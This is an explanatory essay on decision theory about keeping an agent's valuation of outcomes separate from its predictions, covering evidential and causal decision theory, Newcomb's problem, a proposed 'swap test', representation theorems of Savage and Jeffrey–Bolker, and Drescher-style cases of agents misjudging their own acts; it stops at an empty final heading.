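# Keeping an agent's valuation of outcomes separate from its predictions of what its actions lead to

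## Acts, outcomes, predictions and values: the parts of a decision

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, a computer program) ought to choose when it cannot be sure what its choice will lead to. In the standard account, the agent predicts what each option would lead to, separately settles how much it wants each of those results, and takes the option that scores best on the two together. Only the predictions can be factually right or wrong, and wanting a result is no evidence that it will happen.

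A gambler at a roulette table keeps values and predictions separate without effort. This is harder for an agent that knows how it chooses. If it knows that it always takes the best option, it knows before examining the options that whichever one it takes will have been the best. If this knowledge gets into its predictions, an option can look good merely because the agent always takes good options. Decision theorists have proposed several ways to keep it out. But facts about what the agent wants do sometimes belong in its predictions, and distinguishing these cases from the others takes some care.

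### One decision, taken apart

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She has two *acts*, studying and not studying. An *outcome* is what results, described in as much detail as she cares about. She cares about the effort as well as the grade, so there are four outcomes: passing or failing, each with or without studying.

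Her *valuation*, or utility function, assigns a number to each outcome according to how much she wants it. Suppose a pass is worth 100, a fail is worth 0, and the effort of studying subtracts 10. Her *dependence model* describes how likely she thinks each outcome would be if she took each act. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that she already knows the material, in which case she passes whether or not she studies. If she doesn't know it, she can pass only by studying, and even then she might fail. Overall, she passes with probability 0.8 if she studies and 0.3 if she doesn't.

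The value of an act is then a weighted average:

$$V(a)=\sum_o P_a(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $U(o)$ is the utility of outcome $o$ and $P_a(o)$ is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes act $a$. Studying scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70, and not studying scores 0.3 × 100 = 30, so she should study.

The encyclopedia's student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat the chance of passing as the same whether or not he studies. The subscript in $P_a$ prevents this mistake by making the probability depend on the act, and this dependence is the hard part of the formula. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, writes the same sum and remarks that most work on decision theory has dealt with the utilities, and relatively little with the probability that goes with each act.

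### Two readings of the prediction

Decision theories mostly agree on the sum and differ over $P_a$. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability $P(o\mid a)$, the probability of the outcome once one learns that one does the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability that the outcome *would* result if one did the act, with everything the act cannot affect held fixed.

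Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, pin the difference to a single term. Let $s$ be some hidden state of the world that the act does not cause. For EDT,

$$P_a(o)=\sum_s P(o\mid s,a)\,P(s\mid a),$$

and for CDT,

$$P_a(o)=\sum_s P(o\mid s,a)\,P(s).$$

An EDT agent treats the act as evidence about the hidden state, and a CDT agent doesn't. In the exam case, $s$ is whether the student already knows the material. If studying is uncorrelated with knowing the material, the two formulas give the same numbers. But if the students who skip studying mostly know the material already, an EDT student evaluating skipping raises her probability of knowing it above 0.3, while a CDT student leaves hers at 0.3.

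The case for the causal reading goes back to a 1972 letter from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker to David Lewis, published as *Letter to David Lewis* (Stalnaker, 1980). Stalnaker proposed weighting each outcome by the probability of a conditional, "if I did this, that would happen". An act can be evidence for a welcome state without helping to bring it about, and he thought "only an ostrich" would count such evidence as a reason to act. Pearl's example of the mistake is a patient who avoids the doctor to reduce the probability that he is seriously ill. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed Stalnaker's proposal into a theory with two quantities, one for how good the news of an act would be and one for how well the act serves the agent's goals. Lewis and Pearl later each formalized CDT, Lewis with hypotheses about what depends causally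 on what and Pearl with interventions on a causal model.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which the two rules part company is a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. There are two boxes, a transparent one with 1,000 dollars in it and an opaque one. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed which it will be. If she foresaw that the agent would take one box, she put a million dollars in the opaque box, and if she foresaw two, she left it empty. The agent knows all this. In dollars, the payoffs are:

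| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, as in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). An EDT agent reasons that it would be good news to learn that it had left the 1,000 dollars behind, since the opaque box would then almost certainly be full. Slate's *Thinking inside the boxes* (2002) gives the expected payoffs in dollars: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 for taking only the opaque box, and 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000 for taking both. The EDT agent therefore takes only the opaque box.

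A CDT agent starts from the fact that the money is already in the box or isn't. If $q$ is the probability that it is there, taking one box is worth 1,000,000$q$ dollars and taking both is worth 1,000,000$q$ + 1,000, so taking both is better by 1,000 dollars for any $q$. The lazy student's argument has the same form, but the step that failed there is sound here according to CDT, because taking a box has no influence on what the predictor did earlier.

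This happens even if the predictor is much less than 99% reliable. If she is right with probability $R$, one box is worth 1,000,000$R$ to an EDT agent and two are worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000$R$, so one box is better when $R$ exceeds 0.5005, the threshold given in *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026). Everitt and colleagues suggest that choices like this are fairly common because the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance, and they mention employers who judge in advance whom they can trust.

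*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) still finds no consensus on which choice is right after decades of debate. One-boxers point out that they end up rich. Lewis, a two-boxer, replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that the agent has no choice between taking the million and leaving it, whether or not it is there. The question of separation can be addressed without resolving this dispute, because EDT and CDT each specify a $P_a$, and for either theory one can ask whether the agent's wants influenced it.

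### The swap test

*Separation* is the requirement that evidence and logic settle the dependence model, and that the agent's ranking of outcomes does not. The *swap test* is a way of checking for the second half of this. Give the agent a different utility function, hold its evidence about the world fixed, and see whether its dependence model changes. If $E$ is the evidence, the agent passes when

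$$P_a(o;E,U)=P_a(o;E,U')$$

for every act, every outcome and every pair of utility functions $U$ and $U'$.

Try it on the student. Suppose she now wants to fail, because a fail would release her from a course that her parents chose for her, so that a fail is worth 100 and a pass nothing. Not studying now scores 0.7 × 100 = 70 and studying scores 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × (−10) = 10. Her choice flips, as it should, while the 0.8 and the 0.3 stay where they were. (Passing the test doesn't make a model any good. A student who believes that black cats cause failed exams, and would believe it whatever she wanted, passes too.)

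An EDT agent in Newcomb's problem can also pass the test. It assigns probability 0.99 to the box being full given that it takes one box, and would do so even if it had no use for money, because the figure comes from the predictor's record. Any problem with treating acts as evidence is therefore not that the agent's wants affect its predictions. The test is harder to apply to CDT's $q$. Stalnaker accepted that someone who takes both boxes should afterwards bet that the million isn't there, and an agent that knows its own wants can often guess beforehand what the predictor foresaw. If the predictor relied on those wants, a change in them is itself evidence about the box, so it is unclear what holding the evidence fixed means.

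The test forbids valuations from influencing predictions, but not the reverse. Fioretti (2009), in *Either, Or. Exploration of an Emerging Decision Theory*, illustrates the usual demand for independence with Aesop's fox, who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has let her judgement of what is feasible change what she wants, which separation as defined here allows. She would violate it if she wanted the grapes so badly that she judged them to be within reach.

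Economists have come close to running the swap test on people. Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict a later price. Half were "Farmers", who earned more if the price turned out high, and half were "Bakers", who earned more if it turned out low. Both groups saw the same charts and got a bonus for accuracy. Farmers predicted significantly higher prices than Bakers, and raising the maximum bonus from £1 to £5 did not shrink the gap.

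Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, report that a later team failed to replicate that result and found a tilt towards pessimism instead. In their own experiments, a total of 1,714 participants had to say which of two patterns they had just seen, when one of the two might bring an electric shock or a loss of money. The threat switched between the patterns from trial to trial, and participants were worse at recognising a pattern when it carried the threat. The effect vanished when the stakes were gains. So people seem to fail the test under threat, but the evidence that they fail it for prizes is weak.

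### Three things that separation can mean

Keeping valuation separate from prediction may mean having any of three properties. An agent can have one without another, so each needs its own name.

*Invariance* means that the dependence model does not vary with the utility function, which is what the swap test checks. *Rule-free prediction* means that the agent does not predict an outcome by reasoning through its own rule of choice, as in "I only take the best act, so if I take this one it will turn out best". *Divisibility* means that an observer can divide the agent's preferences into beliefs and values. Here and below, "separation" without a qualifier means the requirement that invariance tests.

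If Mayraz's result is right, his Farmers lack invariance but have rule-free prediction. Nothing they could do would move the price of wheat, so they had no choice of their own to reason through. The reverse case is a man who knows that he compares every dish on a menu before ordering. He predicts that if he asks for the full menu, he will still be reading when the kitchen closes. He reasons through his own rule of choice to make this prediction, but it would be the same whether he preferred the fish or the lamb. The prediction is also correct, which suggests that a flat ban on such reasoning would rule out some good predictions.

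Such reasoning is hard to rule out once the agent is part of the world it models. Sjölander writes the agent's subjective model and its decision theory as two separate variables, but since the modeled world includes the agent, nothing obvious stops the model from containing the decision theory as well. In his notation, the model also predicts the utility. Separating the two variables leaves open whether what the agent wants influences its model.

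Divisibility can fail for an agent with the other two properties. Someone who leaves her umbrella at home may think rain unlikely or may not mind getting wet, and in general more than one pairing of beliefs with values can fit the same preferences. Sometimes an agent may not even have a utility function to separate from its beliefs. Fioretti cites experiments in which people chose between two bets based on the chance of winning but priced them based on the prize, so they preferred one bet but put a higher price on the other. He thinks such preferences are too unstable for a utility function to exist.

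Divisibility may also be possible without invariance. *Twisting the truth* (2020) describes a formal agent whose payoffs distort its beliefs in a regular way. In one special case, the relative likelihood it assigns to two states depends only on its payoffs in those states. An observer who knew the pattern might be able to undo the distortion.

### Leakage without wishful thinking

*Leakage* is a change in an act's predicted outcome caused by the agent's ranking of outcomes rather than by evidence about the world. One example is wishful thinking about one's own acts, which more careful reasoning would correct. But leakage can also arise by valid inference from true premises about oneself.

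Suppose the student who wants to pass has always taken whichever act served her best, and knows this. Skipping serves her best only if she already knows the material. So if she skips, she knows the material and will pass. Her flatmate could properly conclude this after hearing that she had skipped, but the student concludes it before she has decided. Her probability of passing without studying rises from 0.3 to 1. Skipping now scores 100 against 70 for studying, so she skips.

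The student who wants to fail has the same notes and starts with the same 0.3 probability of passing. Skipping is the better act for her whether or not she knows the material, so supposing that she skips gives her no evidence about whether she knows it, and her probability of passing stays at 0.3. The two students therefore make different predictions for the same act, even though they have the same evidence about the exam and their own preparation.

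The student can make this mistake without any bias. Her premise was true of every choice she had made, and each step of her reasoning follows. The premise was true because her earlier decisions to skip had depended on what she knew. It stops being a safe guide once she uses it to decide, because she then skips without having found out whether she knows the material. A Farmer who learned that he was prone to optimism could correct for it, whereas the student's mistake comes from knowing something accurate about herself.

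CDT blocks this inference. Skipping doesn't cause anyone to know the material, so a CDT student keeps the 0.3 and studies. But CDT doesn't protect against such errors in general, because it tells an agent how to use causal probabilities without specifying how to form them. A CDT agent that judged its own prospects the way the Farmers judged the price of wheat would also fail the swap test.

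## Why keep valuation and prediction apart

The student who reasoned her way out of studying drew an inference that would have been sound if her flatmate had drawn it, which raises the question of whether separation is a requirement or only a tidy habit. Its defenders can argue that an agent has to work out a decision in a particular order, that one model can conveniently serve changing goals, and that only evidence can correct a prediction. These arguments all have some force, but none supports separation without exceptions. The most serious objection is to their shared assumption that an agent's beliefs and values are distinct.

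### Predictions before rankings

An agent calculates an act's score from the probabilities $P_a(o)$, so it needs those probabilities before it can rank the acts. If the ranking also helped set the probabilities, it could influence the same probabilities used to justify it. According to this argument, the agent should therefore settle its predictions first, without using the ranking.

If the student lets her ranking of acts affect her predictions, the ranking can confirm or undermine itself. On her evidence, studying scores 70 and skipping scores 30. Suppose she now treats a pass as certain for whichever act ranks first, because she thinks she ranks acts well. If studying ranks first, it scores 90 against 30 for skipping. If skipping ranks first, it scores 100 against 70 for studying. Whichever act she ranks first stays first, and nothing she knows about the exam favors one ranking over the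 other. A pedestrian who reasons that any road she crosses must be safe to cross is in a similar position. Suppose instead that the student expects to fail by whichever act ranks first, because she grows complacent about it. Studying in first place then scores −10 against 30, and skipping in first place scores 0 against 70, so neither act can stay first.

But people do become complacent, and if the student slackens once she has settled on a plan, a model that ignores this gets her chances wrong. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, describes a government deciding whether to expand the money supply. Expansion raises employment if it surprises the public and causes inflation if it doesn't. To predict which will happen, the government has to consider what the public expects, and if the public bases its expectations on the government's known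 priorities, the government's prediction has to take those priorities into account.

The premise that an agent must complete its predictions before it ranks any outcomes is too strong, because an agent can sometimes solve for the two together, as game theorists do when they look for an equilibrium. I think the argument still supports a narrower claim, that any link from ranking to prediction needs evidence, and that when several combinations of rankings and predictions are stable, the agent's preference for one is not evidence that it is the true one.

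According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Isaac Levi holds that an agent has no degrees of belief about its own acts while it is still deliberating. James Joyce, another philosopher, replies that it may have them, and that an agent who regards herself as free need not fit them to her past record, since her decision is itself new evidence about what she will do. This reasoning applies to a student's belief that she will study, but not to her belief that she will pass, because deciding to pass doesn't make it true.

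### One model for changing goals

The second argument, a practical one, is that goals often change faster than the facts about which actions lead to which outcomes, and relearning those facts each time takes a lot of effort. An agent whose model doesn't depend on its goals can keep the model when the goals change.

Shaffer (2009), in *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals*, works through an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be bad. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Shaffer gives the egg a 0.5 probability of being good. Breaking it into the bowl is worth 6 if the egg is good and 1 if it is bad, using the saucer is worth 4 or 3, and throwing it away is worth 2 or 5, so all three acts have an expected value of 3.5. If the cook comes to dislike washing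 up and takes a point off both saucer outcomes, the expected value of using the saucer drops to 2.5, but the probability that the egg is good stays at 0.5. If his hope for a six-egg omelette had raised that probability, he would have to work out by how much and correct for it before using the probability for anything else.

This is an argument from economy, and it doesn't apply to an agent that will only ever have one goal. Goals also shape a model harmlessly by determining which questions it has to cover. *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making* (Samet and Schmeidler, 2022) gives the example of Eve, a researcher who has sent a paper to a journal and cares only whether the journal accepts it, rejects it or asks for a revision. She may hope that Alice handles the paper rather than Bob, but only because Alice is more likely to accept it. An author who wanted to befriend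 Alice would need a more detailed list of outcomes. The swap test therefore has to compare two models' predictions on the same questions.

Another difficulty is that valuations can contain hidden predictions. One of Savage's examples of an outcome is a refreshing swim with friends. Broome points out that a swimmer may get cramp and drown, so how much someone wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks that is. She cannot simply reuse her utility for "a swim" at a colder lake, where the risk may differ. The remedy is to describe outcomes so fully that nothing the agent cares about remains uncertain. For someone prone to regret, that includes what would have happened if she had acted differently. Broome allows that complete possible worlds might serve as outcomes, but nobody can list those. In practice, the argument for separating valuation from prediction works to the extent that the descriptions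 are full enough.

### Correction by evidence

The third argument is that an agent's wants can introduce error into its predictions. Only evidence bears on whether a prediction is right, so the agent has no good reason to change a prediction because of what it wants.

How much harm wishful thinking does depends on where it enters the calculation. The student starts with a 0.3 probability of knowing the material, which is odds of 3 to 7. Suppose she is two thirds as likely to get a hard practice question wrong if she knows the material as if she doesn't. Ten wrong answers should then lower her estimate to about 0.007. If wishful thinking doubles her odds once, at the start, she ends at about 0.015, which is about twice what it should be but does little harm. If it doubles them again at every question, each wrong answer multiplies her odds by 4/3 instead of 2/3, so her estimate gets less accurate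 as evidence accumulates, rising from 0.3 to about 0.88 after ten wrong answers.

Someone might object that the cost of a mistake ought to influence a prediction. An engineer should surely be more worried about a bridge than about a garden shed. But the cost of a collapse is already in her utilities, where even a small probability of collapse counts heavily. If she raises the probability as well, she counts the cost twice. (The cost is a good reason to inspect the bridge again, which is a different matter.)

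The premise is weaker when the evidence doesn't determine a single probability. Two careful people with the same evidence may start from different probabilities. If evidence and logic allow anything from 0.2 to 0.4, an agent that picks 0.4 because it finds that number appealing violates separation but contradicts nothing it knows. The only objection the argument supports is that the choice was arbitrary, and any other choice might have been arbitrary too.

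### What choices leave open in Savage's framework

Many decision theorists infer an agent's beliefs and values from its preferences. In Savage's framework, an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts obey certain axioms, they match a ranking by expected utility, with exactly one probability function and a utility function that is unique apart from its unit and zero point. This seems to offer a way to infer beliefs from choices.

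But take two states, and an act that pays $x_1$ pounds in the first and $x_2$ in the second. Then

$$0.5\,x_1+0.5\,x_2 \;=\; 0.8\left(\frac{x_1}{1.6}\right)+0.2\left(\frac{x_2}{0.4}\right).$$

The left side describes someone who thinks the two states are equally likely and values a pound equally in both. The right side describes someone who thinks the first state is four times as likely as the second, but values a pound there a quarter as much as in the second. Both people would give any particular act the same score, so their choices between acts can't tell us which person is which. Any other positive probabilities would also give the same scores if we rescaled the utilities in each state to compensate.

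Savage rules out the right side by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state, which leaves only the probabilities 0.5 and 0.5. Part of this assumption shows up in choices, since his postulate P4 requires that if someone would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, changing the prize does not reverse that preference. The rest can't be detected from choices, because the two people rank acts identically and therefore satisfy the same axioms about preferences. Savage's uniqueness theorem picks the first description because it considers only descriptions in which an outcome's utility is the same in every state.

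The economists Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Jacques Drèze worked on cases where a person's bets don't consistently show which of two events he thinks is more likely. *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1991) uses the example of life insurance. Suppose a man is equally likely to be alive or dead. He values $x$ dollars at $x$ if he is alive and at $\sqrt{x}$ if he is dead, because he is more cautious about what he leaves behind. He is alive in event $F$, which has probability 1/20, and dead in event $G$, which has probability 1/3. A prize of 100 dollars is worth 100/20 = 5 to him if it is paid on $F$ and 10/3 ≈ 3.3 if it is paid on $G$. A prize of 25 dollars is worth 25/20 = 1.25 on $F$ and 5/3 ≈ 1.7 on $G$. Judging by his bets, he thinks $F$ is more likely than $G$ when the prize is large and less likely when it is small.

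Karni and Schmeidler suggest choosing one division by convention, scaling the utilities so that an extra dollar at the agent's current wealth is worth the same in every state. Economists need a convention like this to state results about expected returns. Karni and Schmeidler acknowledge that the resulting probabilities may not match the agent's beliefs. The probabilities also vary with his wealth. For the insured man, the convention gives death a probability of about 0.09 if he has 25 dollars and about 0.05 if he has 100, although he has learned nothing about his health. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) compares two sets of axioms for preferences like his. One relies on an arbitrary auxiliary probability, so it doesn't guarantee a unique answer, while the other, which Karni and Schmeidler first designed, does better in this respect.

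Savage's uniqueness result also depends on the expected-utility formula. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* considers replacing each probability $p$ with $9p+1$. An agent could store these numbers, multiply them by the utilities, add up the results and subtract the sum of the utilities. The result would be nine times the expected utility, so the agent would make exactly the same choices. Choices alone therefore don't rule out $9p+1$ as a degree of belief, though few people would call it one.

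### The Jeffrey–Bolker transformation

Savage's method requires the agent to rank gambles that could not exist, such as Broome's example of one in which tomorrow's weather is fine if a coin lands heads. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised the standard form of EDT, which does without such gambles, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. Bolker's *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967) presents the theorems on when probabilities and utilities exist and how far preferences determine them.

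In this framework both probability and utility attach to propositions, and "I study" is as much a proposition as "I pass". The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If $A$ and $B$ cannot both be true,

$$V(A\lor B)=\frac{P(A)V(A)+P(B)V(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}.$$

Because the agent ranks fewer things, its preferences determine less. In place of $P$ and $V$ one can use

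$$P'(A)=P(A)\,\bigl(cV(A)+d\bigr),\qquad V'(A)=\frac{aV(A)+b}{cV(A)+d},$$

and every preference stays the same, provided that

$$ad-bc>0,\qquad cV(T)+d=1,\qquad cV(A)+d>0 \text{ for every } A.$$

Here $T$ is the proposition that is always true, and $A$ is any proposition except the contradictory one. The first condition makes $V'$ increase with $V$, which preserves the order. The second makes the new probabilities sum to 1, and the third keeps them positive. The averaging rule still holds because $P'(A)V'(A)=P(A)(aV(A)+b)$, so the products of probability and value still add up across mutually exclusive propositions.

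Suppose that things turn out well or badly with probability 0.5 each, that the good outcome has value 1 and the bad one −1, and that no proposition has a value outside that range. Then $V(T)=0$. Take $a=1$, $b=0$, $c=0.5$ and $d=1$, which satisfy all three conditions. The multiplier $cV+d$ is 1.5 for the good outcome and 0.5 for the bad one, so:

| | $P$ | $V$ | $P'$ | $V'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
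| Good outcome | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| Bad outcome | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

Both outcomes now have lower values, but the good one has become more likely and the bad one less likely. The value of $T$ is still 0, since 0.75 × 2/3 − 0.25 × 2 = 0. Mixed propositions also keep their places in the ranking. For example, learning that either the bad outcome or one particular half of the good one will happen has value −1/3 on the old numbers and −0.4 on the new, which is between the values of the bad outcome and $T$ in both cases.

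This complicates separation because the agent's preferences support two descriptions equally well. An observer who credits the agent with $P'$ might suspect that its wants have raised its probability for the good outcome from 0.5 to 0.75. Another observer can describe the same agent as having unbiased predictions and different tastes.

The freedom has limits. Samet and Schmeidler show that when there are finitely many outcomes, the possible probabilities for them lie along a single line from pessimistic to optimistic, and each point on the line has its own utilities. Eve might think rejection, revision and acceptance equally likely and value them at 0, 0.5 and 1. The same preferences fit probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 with values of 0, 0.75 and 1. In the second description, she thinks acceptance is more likely but values it only 0.25 more than revision, instead of 0.5 more.

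There is an exception when $V$ has neither an upper nor a lower limit. In that case $cV(A)+d$ can stay positive for every $A$ only if $c=0$, so $d=1$ and the probabilities cannot change. The discussion of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions two ways to get unique probabilities, which are to assume unbounded utility or to take the agent's comparative judgments of probability as given. Broome finds it unclear what feature of someone's preferences would mark them as unbounded. Resting separation on unbounded utility would also be odd, because whether an agent had definite beliefs would then depend on how extreme its tastes were.

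### A demand on how the agent computes

The objection refutes divisibility, the idea that an observer can divide an agent's preferences into beliefs and values. It does not refute separation in the sense of invariance, which is a requirement on how a procedure computes its predictions. A procedure can meet or fail that requirement regardless of what an observer can infer from its preferences.

Two programs can store different probabilities and still always make the same choices. The first stores a probability of 0.5 for each of two states and values $x$ pounds at $x$ in both. The second stores probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and values $x$ pounds at $x/1.6$ in the first state and $x/0.4$ in the second. If the stored utilities are overwritten so that both programs value $x$ pounds at $x$ in both states, their choices can differ. Offered either 2 pounds in the first state or 3 pounds in the second,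 the first program compares 1 with 1.5 and takes the 3 pounds, while the second compares 1.6 with 0.6 and takes the 2 pounds. Their predictions already differed before the change, as anyone could have seen by reading the stored probabilities. Neither program fails the swap test, because the probabilities stayed the same when the utilities changed. A program would fail if it recalculated its 0.8 from the new utilities without evidence that the two were connected.

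New evidence would not have exposed the difference. Karni and Schmeidler note that if two such agents update on the same evidence by Bayes' rule, they reach different probabilities but still have the same preferences. Suppose the programs learn something that is twice as likely in the first state as in the second. The first program moves to 2/3 and 1/3, and the second to 8/9 and 1/9. After multiplying by their utilities, both give a pound in the first state twice the weight of a pound in the second. So the argument from correction works only if we can see the predictions. If the first state comes up half the time, the second program's 0.8 is wrong, but we couldn't tell that even from a complete record of its choices.

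This reply creates a difficulty for anyone who defines belief by preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who is confused about bets on a coin. His preferences are as if he gave heads a 60% chance, while the record of past tosses leads him to believe 40%. If his beliefs are defined as the probabilities that fit his preferences, he has no 40% belief for his preferences to contradict. The encyclopedia adds that on this definition the rule of maximizing expected utility requires only that preferences be coherent. Someone who accepts the definition can still compare an agent's probabilities before and after a change of taste, but the result depends on the convention used to derive them from preferences. Under one convention, the insured man's probability of death moved from 0.09 to 0.05 without any leakage.

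The alternative is to treat belief as a separate starting point. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, begins with two rankings, one of what the agent finds more likely and one of what it prefers, and derives a unique probability function from them. His theorem can serve both EDT and CDT. He thinks it "wrong-headed" to reduce the laws of rational belief to those of rational desire. The ranking of likelihoods then has to come from something other than choices. For a person, this means asking her or looking at the information she had. Her answers may be unreliable, but Samet and Schmeidler point out that theories that start from preferences also depend on what people report, because nobody can really offer her all the choices these theories require.

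One can inspect a program's internals, but it may not store probabilities and utilities separately. It could store only the weights it puts on a pound in each state, 0.5 and 0.5, without recording how much of each is probability and how much is utility. Such a program would choose exactly as the other two programs did before anyone changed their utilities. It has no dependence model, so separation doesn't apply to it. But if its owner's goals change, it has no predictions to carry over and must learn its weights again.

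## How knowing that one chooses well distorts prediction

The student who reasoned her way out of studying had not yet found out whether she knew the material. An agent can make a similar mistake even after it has looked at the evidence and seen that it counts against an act. The usual example, crossing a road, comes from the computer scientist Gary Drescher. His book *Good and Real* (2006) aims to show how choice can exist in a world where physical law determines everything, and its account of choice helps explain why the mistake is hard to avoid.

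### Predicting acts that never happen

Drescher (2009), in the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, imagines a virtual world whose program fixes everything that will happen. An agent in this world stands between fruit and a cliff. It works out that moving right would get it the fruit and moving left would make it fall. It prefers the fruit, so it moves right. The program determined this move in advance, but the agent still compared its options, just as a computer still adds up a list of numbers when only one total is possible. Drescher calls such an agent a choice machine and thinks people are choice machines too. Clark (2006), in a review of *Good and Real*, quotes a passage in which Drescher compares choosing to the spinning of a motor, which exerts force even though its motion was predetermined.

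On this account, the agent has to predict what would happen if it moved left, even though it never will. It stays away from the cliff because of that prediction. But in a deterministic world, it could not have moved left unless something else had also been different, such as the laws of physics, the past or its own preferences. Before it can predict the results of moving left, it needs a view of what else would be different.

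### Crossing the road

According to Clark, Drescher's book uses the example of crossing a street safely to lead up to Newcomb's problem. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009) responds to Drescher's ideas. In the discussion below the post, Yudkowsky describes the mistake as believing that deciding to cross the road makes it safe.

Suppose the road is safe with probability 0.3. It looks clear in 95% of safe cases and 1% of unsafe ones, and the agent crosses only if it looks clear. Then

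$$P(\text{safe}\mid\text{cross})=\frac{0.3\times0.95}{0.3\times0.95+0.7\times0.01}=\frac{0.285}{0.292}\approx0.98.$$

There is nothing wrong with this number. Someone who hears that the agent has crossed should be 98% confident that the road was safe.

Now suppose crossing safely is worth 10, being hit −100 and waiting 0. Crossing is then worthwhile if the road is safe with probability above 100/110, or about 0.91. If the agent uses the 0.98 before it has looked, it values crossing at about 7 and steps out without looking. But an unchecked road is safe with probability only 0.3, so crossing is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 100 = −67.

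The 0.98 depends on what the agent wants. An armored robot that loses nothing in a collision would cross whatever it saw, so its crossing is no evidence about the traffic, and the robot's probability stays at 0.3. The robot and the first agent have the same evidence about the road but make different predictions, so this way of predicting fails the swap test.

Looking first seems to solve the problem. If the road looks clear, it is safe with probability 0.98 and the agent should cross. If it doesn't look clear, the probability is

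$$P(\text{safe}\mid\text{not clear})=\frac{0.3\times0.05}{0.3\times0.05+0.7\times0.99}=\frac{0.015}{0.708}\approx0.02.$$

To evaluate crossing, though, an EDT agent needs the probability that the road is safe given that it doesn't look clear *and the agent crosses*. The agent never crosses a road that doesn't look clear, so this condition has probability zero. Calculated as a ratio, the conditional probability is then 0/0, which is undefined. Some theories treat conditional probability as a basic quantity that can have a value even in such cases, but the agent still has to decide what that value is.

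### Slips and good reasons

How the agent fills the gap depends on how it explains the crossing. If it would have crossed only through a random slip, the crossing has no connection with the traffic, and the probability that the road is safe stays at about 0.02. If it would have crossed only because it had noticed something reassuring, such as the approaching car coming to a stop, the probability goes back up to, say, 0.98. If $w$ is the probability that the crossing would be a slip, then

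$$P(\text{safe}\mid\text{cross, not clear})=0.02\,w+0.98\,(1-w).$$

Crossing looks better than waiting when $w$ is below about 0.07. Suppose that, for every 100,000 times the agent reaches a road that doesn't look clear, it expects to cross 100 times by a slip and 100 times because it has noticed something reassuring. Then $w$ is 0.5, the road is safe with probability 0.5 given that the agent crosses, and the agent waits. If an engineer then improves the agent so that it slips only once in 100,000 times, $w$ falls to about 0.01, the probability rises to 0.97, and the agent walks into traffic. The road hasn't changed, but the agent now treats its own improved reliability as evidence that the road is safe.

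The agent's valuation leaks into its predictions when it explains the unexpected act. An agent that thinks well of its own judgment will tend to assume it has a good reason for the act, and such a reason is usually a fact that would make the act turn out well.

The same thing can happen with an act that has nothing to recommend it. A professor who never does anything drastic without a good reason considers slashing the tires of his own car. If he did that, he thinks, he must have needed an unanswerable excuse for missing some event that he dreaded. Say that new tires cost 400 pounds and that missing the event would be worth 1,000 pounds to him. Slashing the tires then scores 600 and leaving them alone scores 0. But he has nothing to get out of today, so he would just lose 400 pounds. Modesty about his judgment doesn't help much. If he allows a 10% chance that he would slash them in a fit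 of madness, the act still scores 0.9 × 600 − 0.1 × 400 = 500. (One proposed repair is for him to imagine a modified copy of himself that slashes the tires simply because someone built it to.)

Schwarz (2019), in *Why would you do that?*, shows that an agent who always supposes a slip can also make bad predictions. He raises the problem as a worry about CDT, which he otherwise accepts. Someone who is afraid of heights sensibly stays away from the edge of a cliff. If she had gone there because of a glitch in her brain, she would presumably have turned round at once and sought medical advice. That isn't what she wants to know about when she asks how good it would be to go to the edge. If she had gone because it made sense to her, she would not have been afraid of heights, and she might well prefer a world in which she stands at the edge unafraid. Decision theory would then wrongly advise her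 to go.

Schwarz's other case is Professor Procrastinate, who declines to write a review because he knows he would never finish it. If we assume that he would have accepted only if accepting made sense, then had he accepted, he would have been a more dutiful man who finished his reviews. On that assumption, he seems to have been wrong to decline. Schwarz thinks that mixing the two explanations combines their problems.

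CDT can handle the traffic, because crossing has no effect on the cars already there and the probability stays at 0.02. But it still has to predict whether the agent would carry on or turn back after stepping off the curb, which depends on why the agent stepped off. A commenter on Schwarz's post suggests holding the agent's beliefs and desires fixed while supposing that the agent has some reason for the act, too weak to justify it but strong enough to make the agent complete it. Schwarz replies that people sometimes act for no reason at all. Someone who walked to the cliff edge for no reason would surely notice that she had made a bizarre mistake, unless she had also lost the ability to reflect on her choices.

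### When the inference is about value itself

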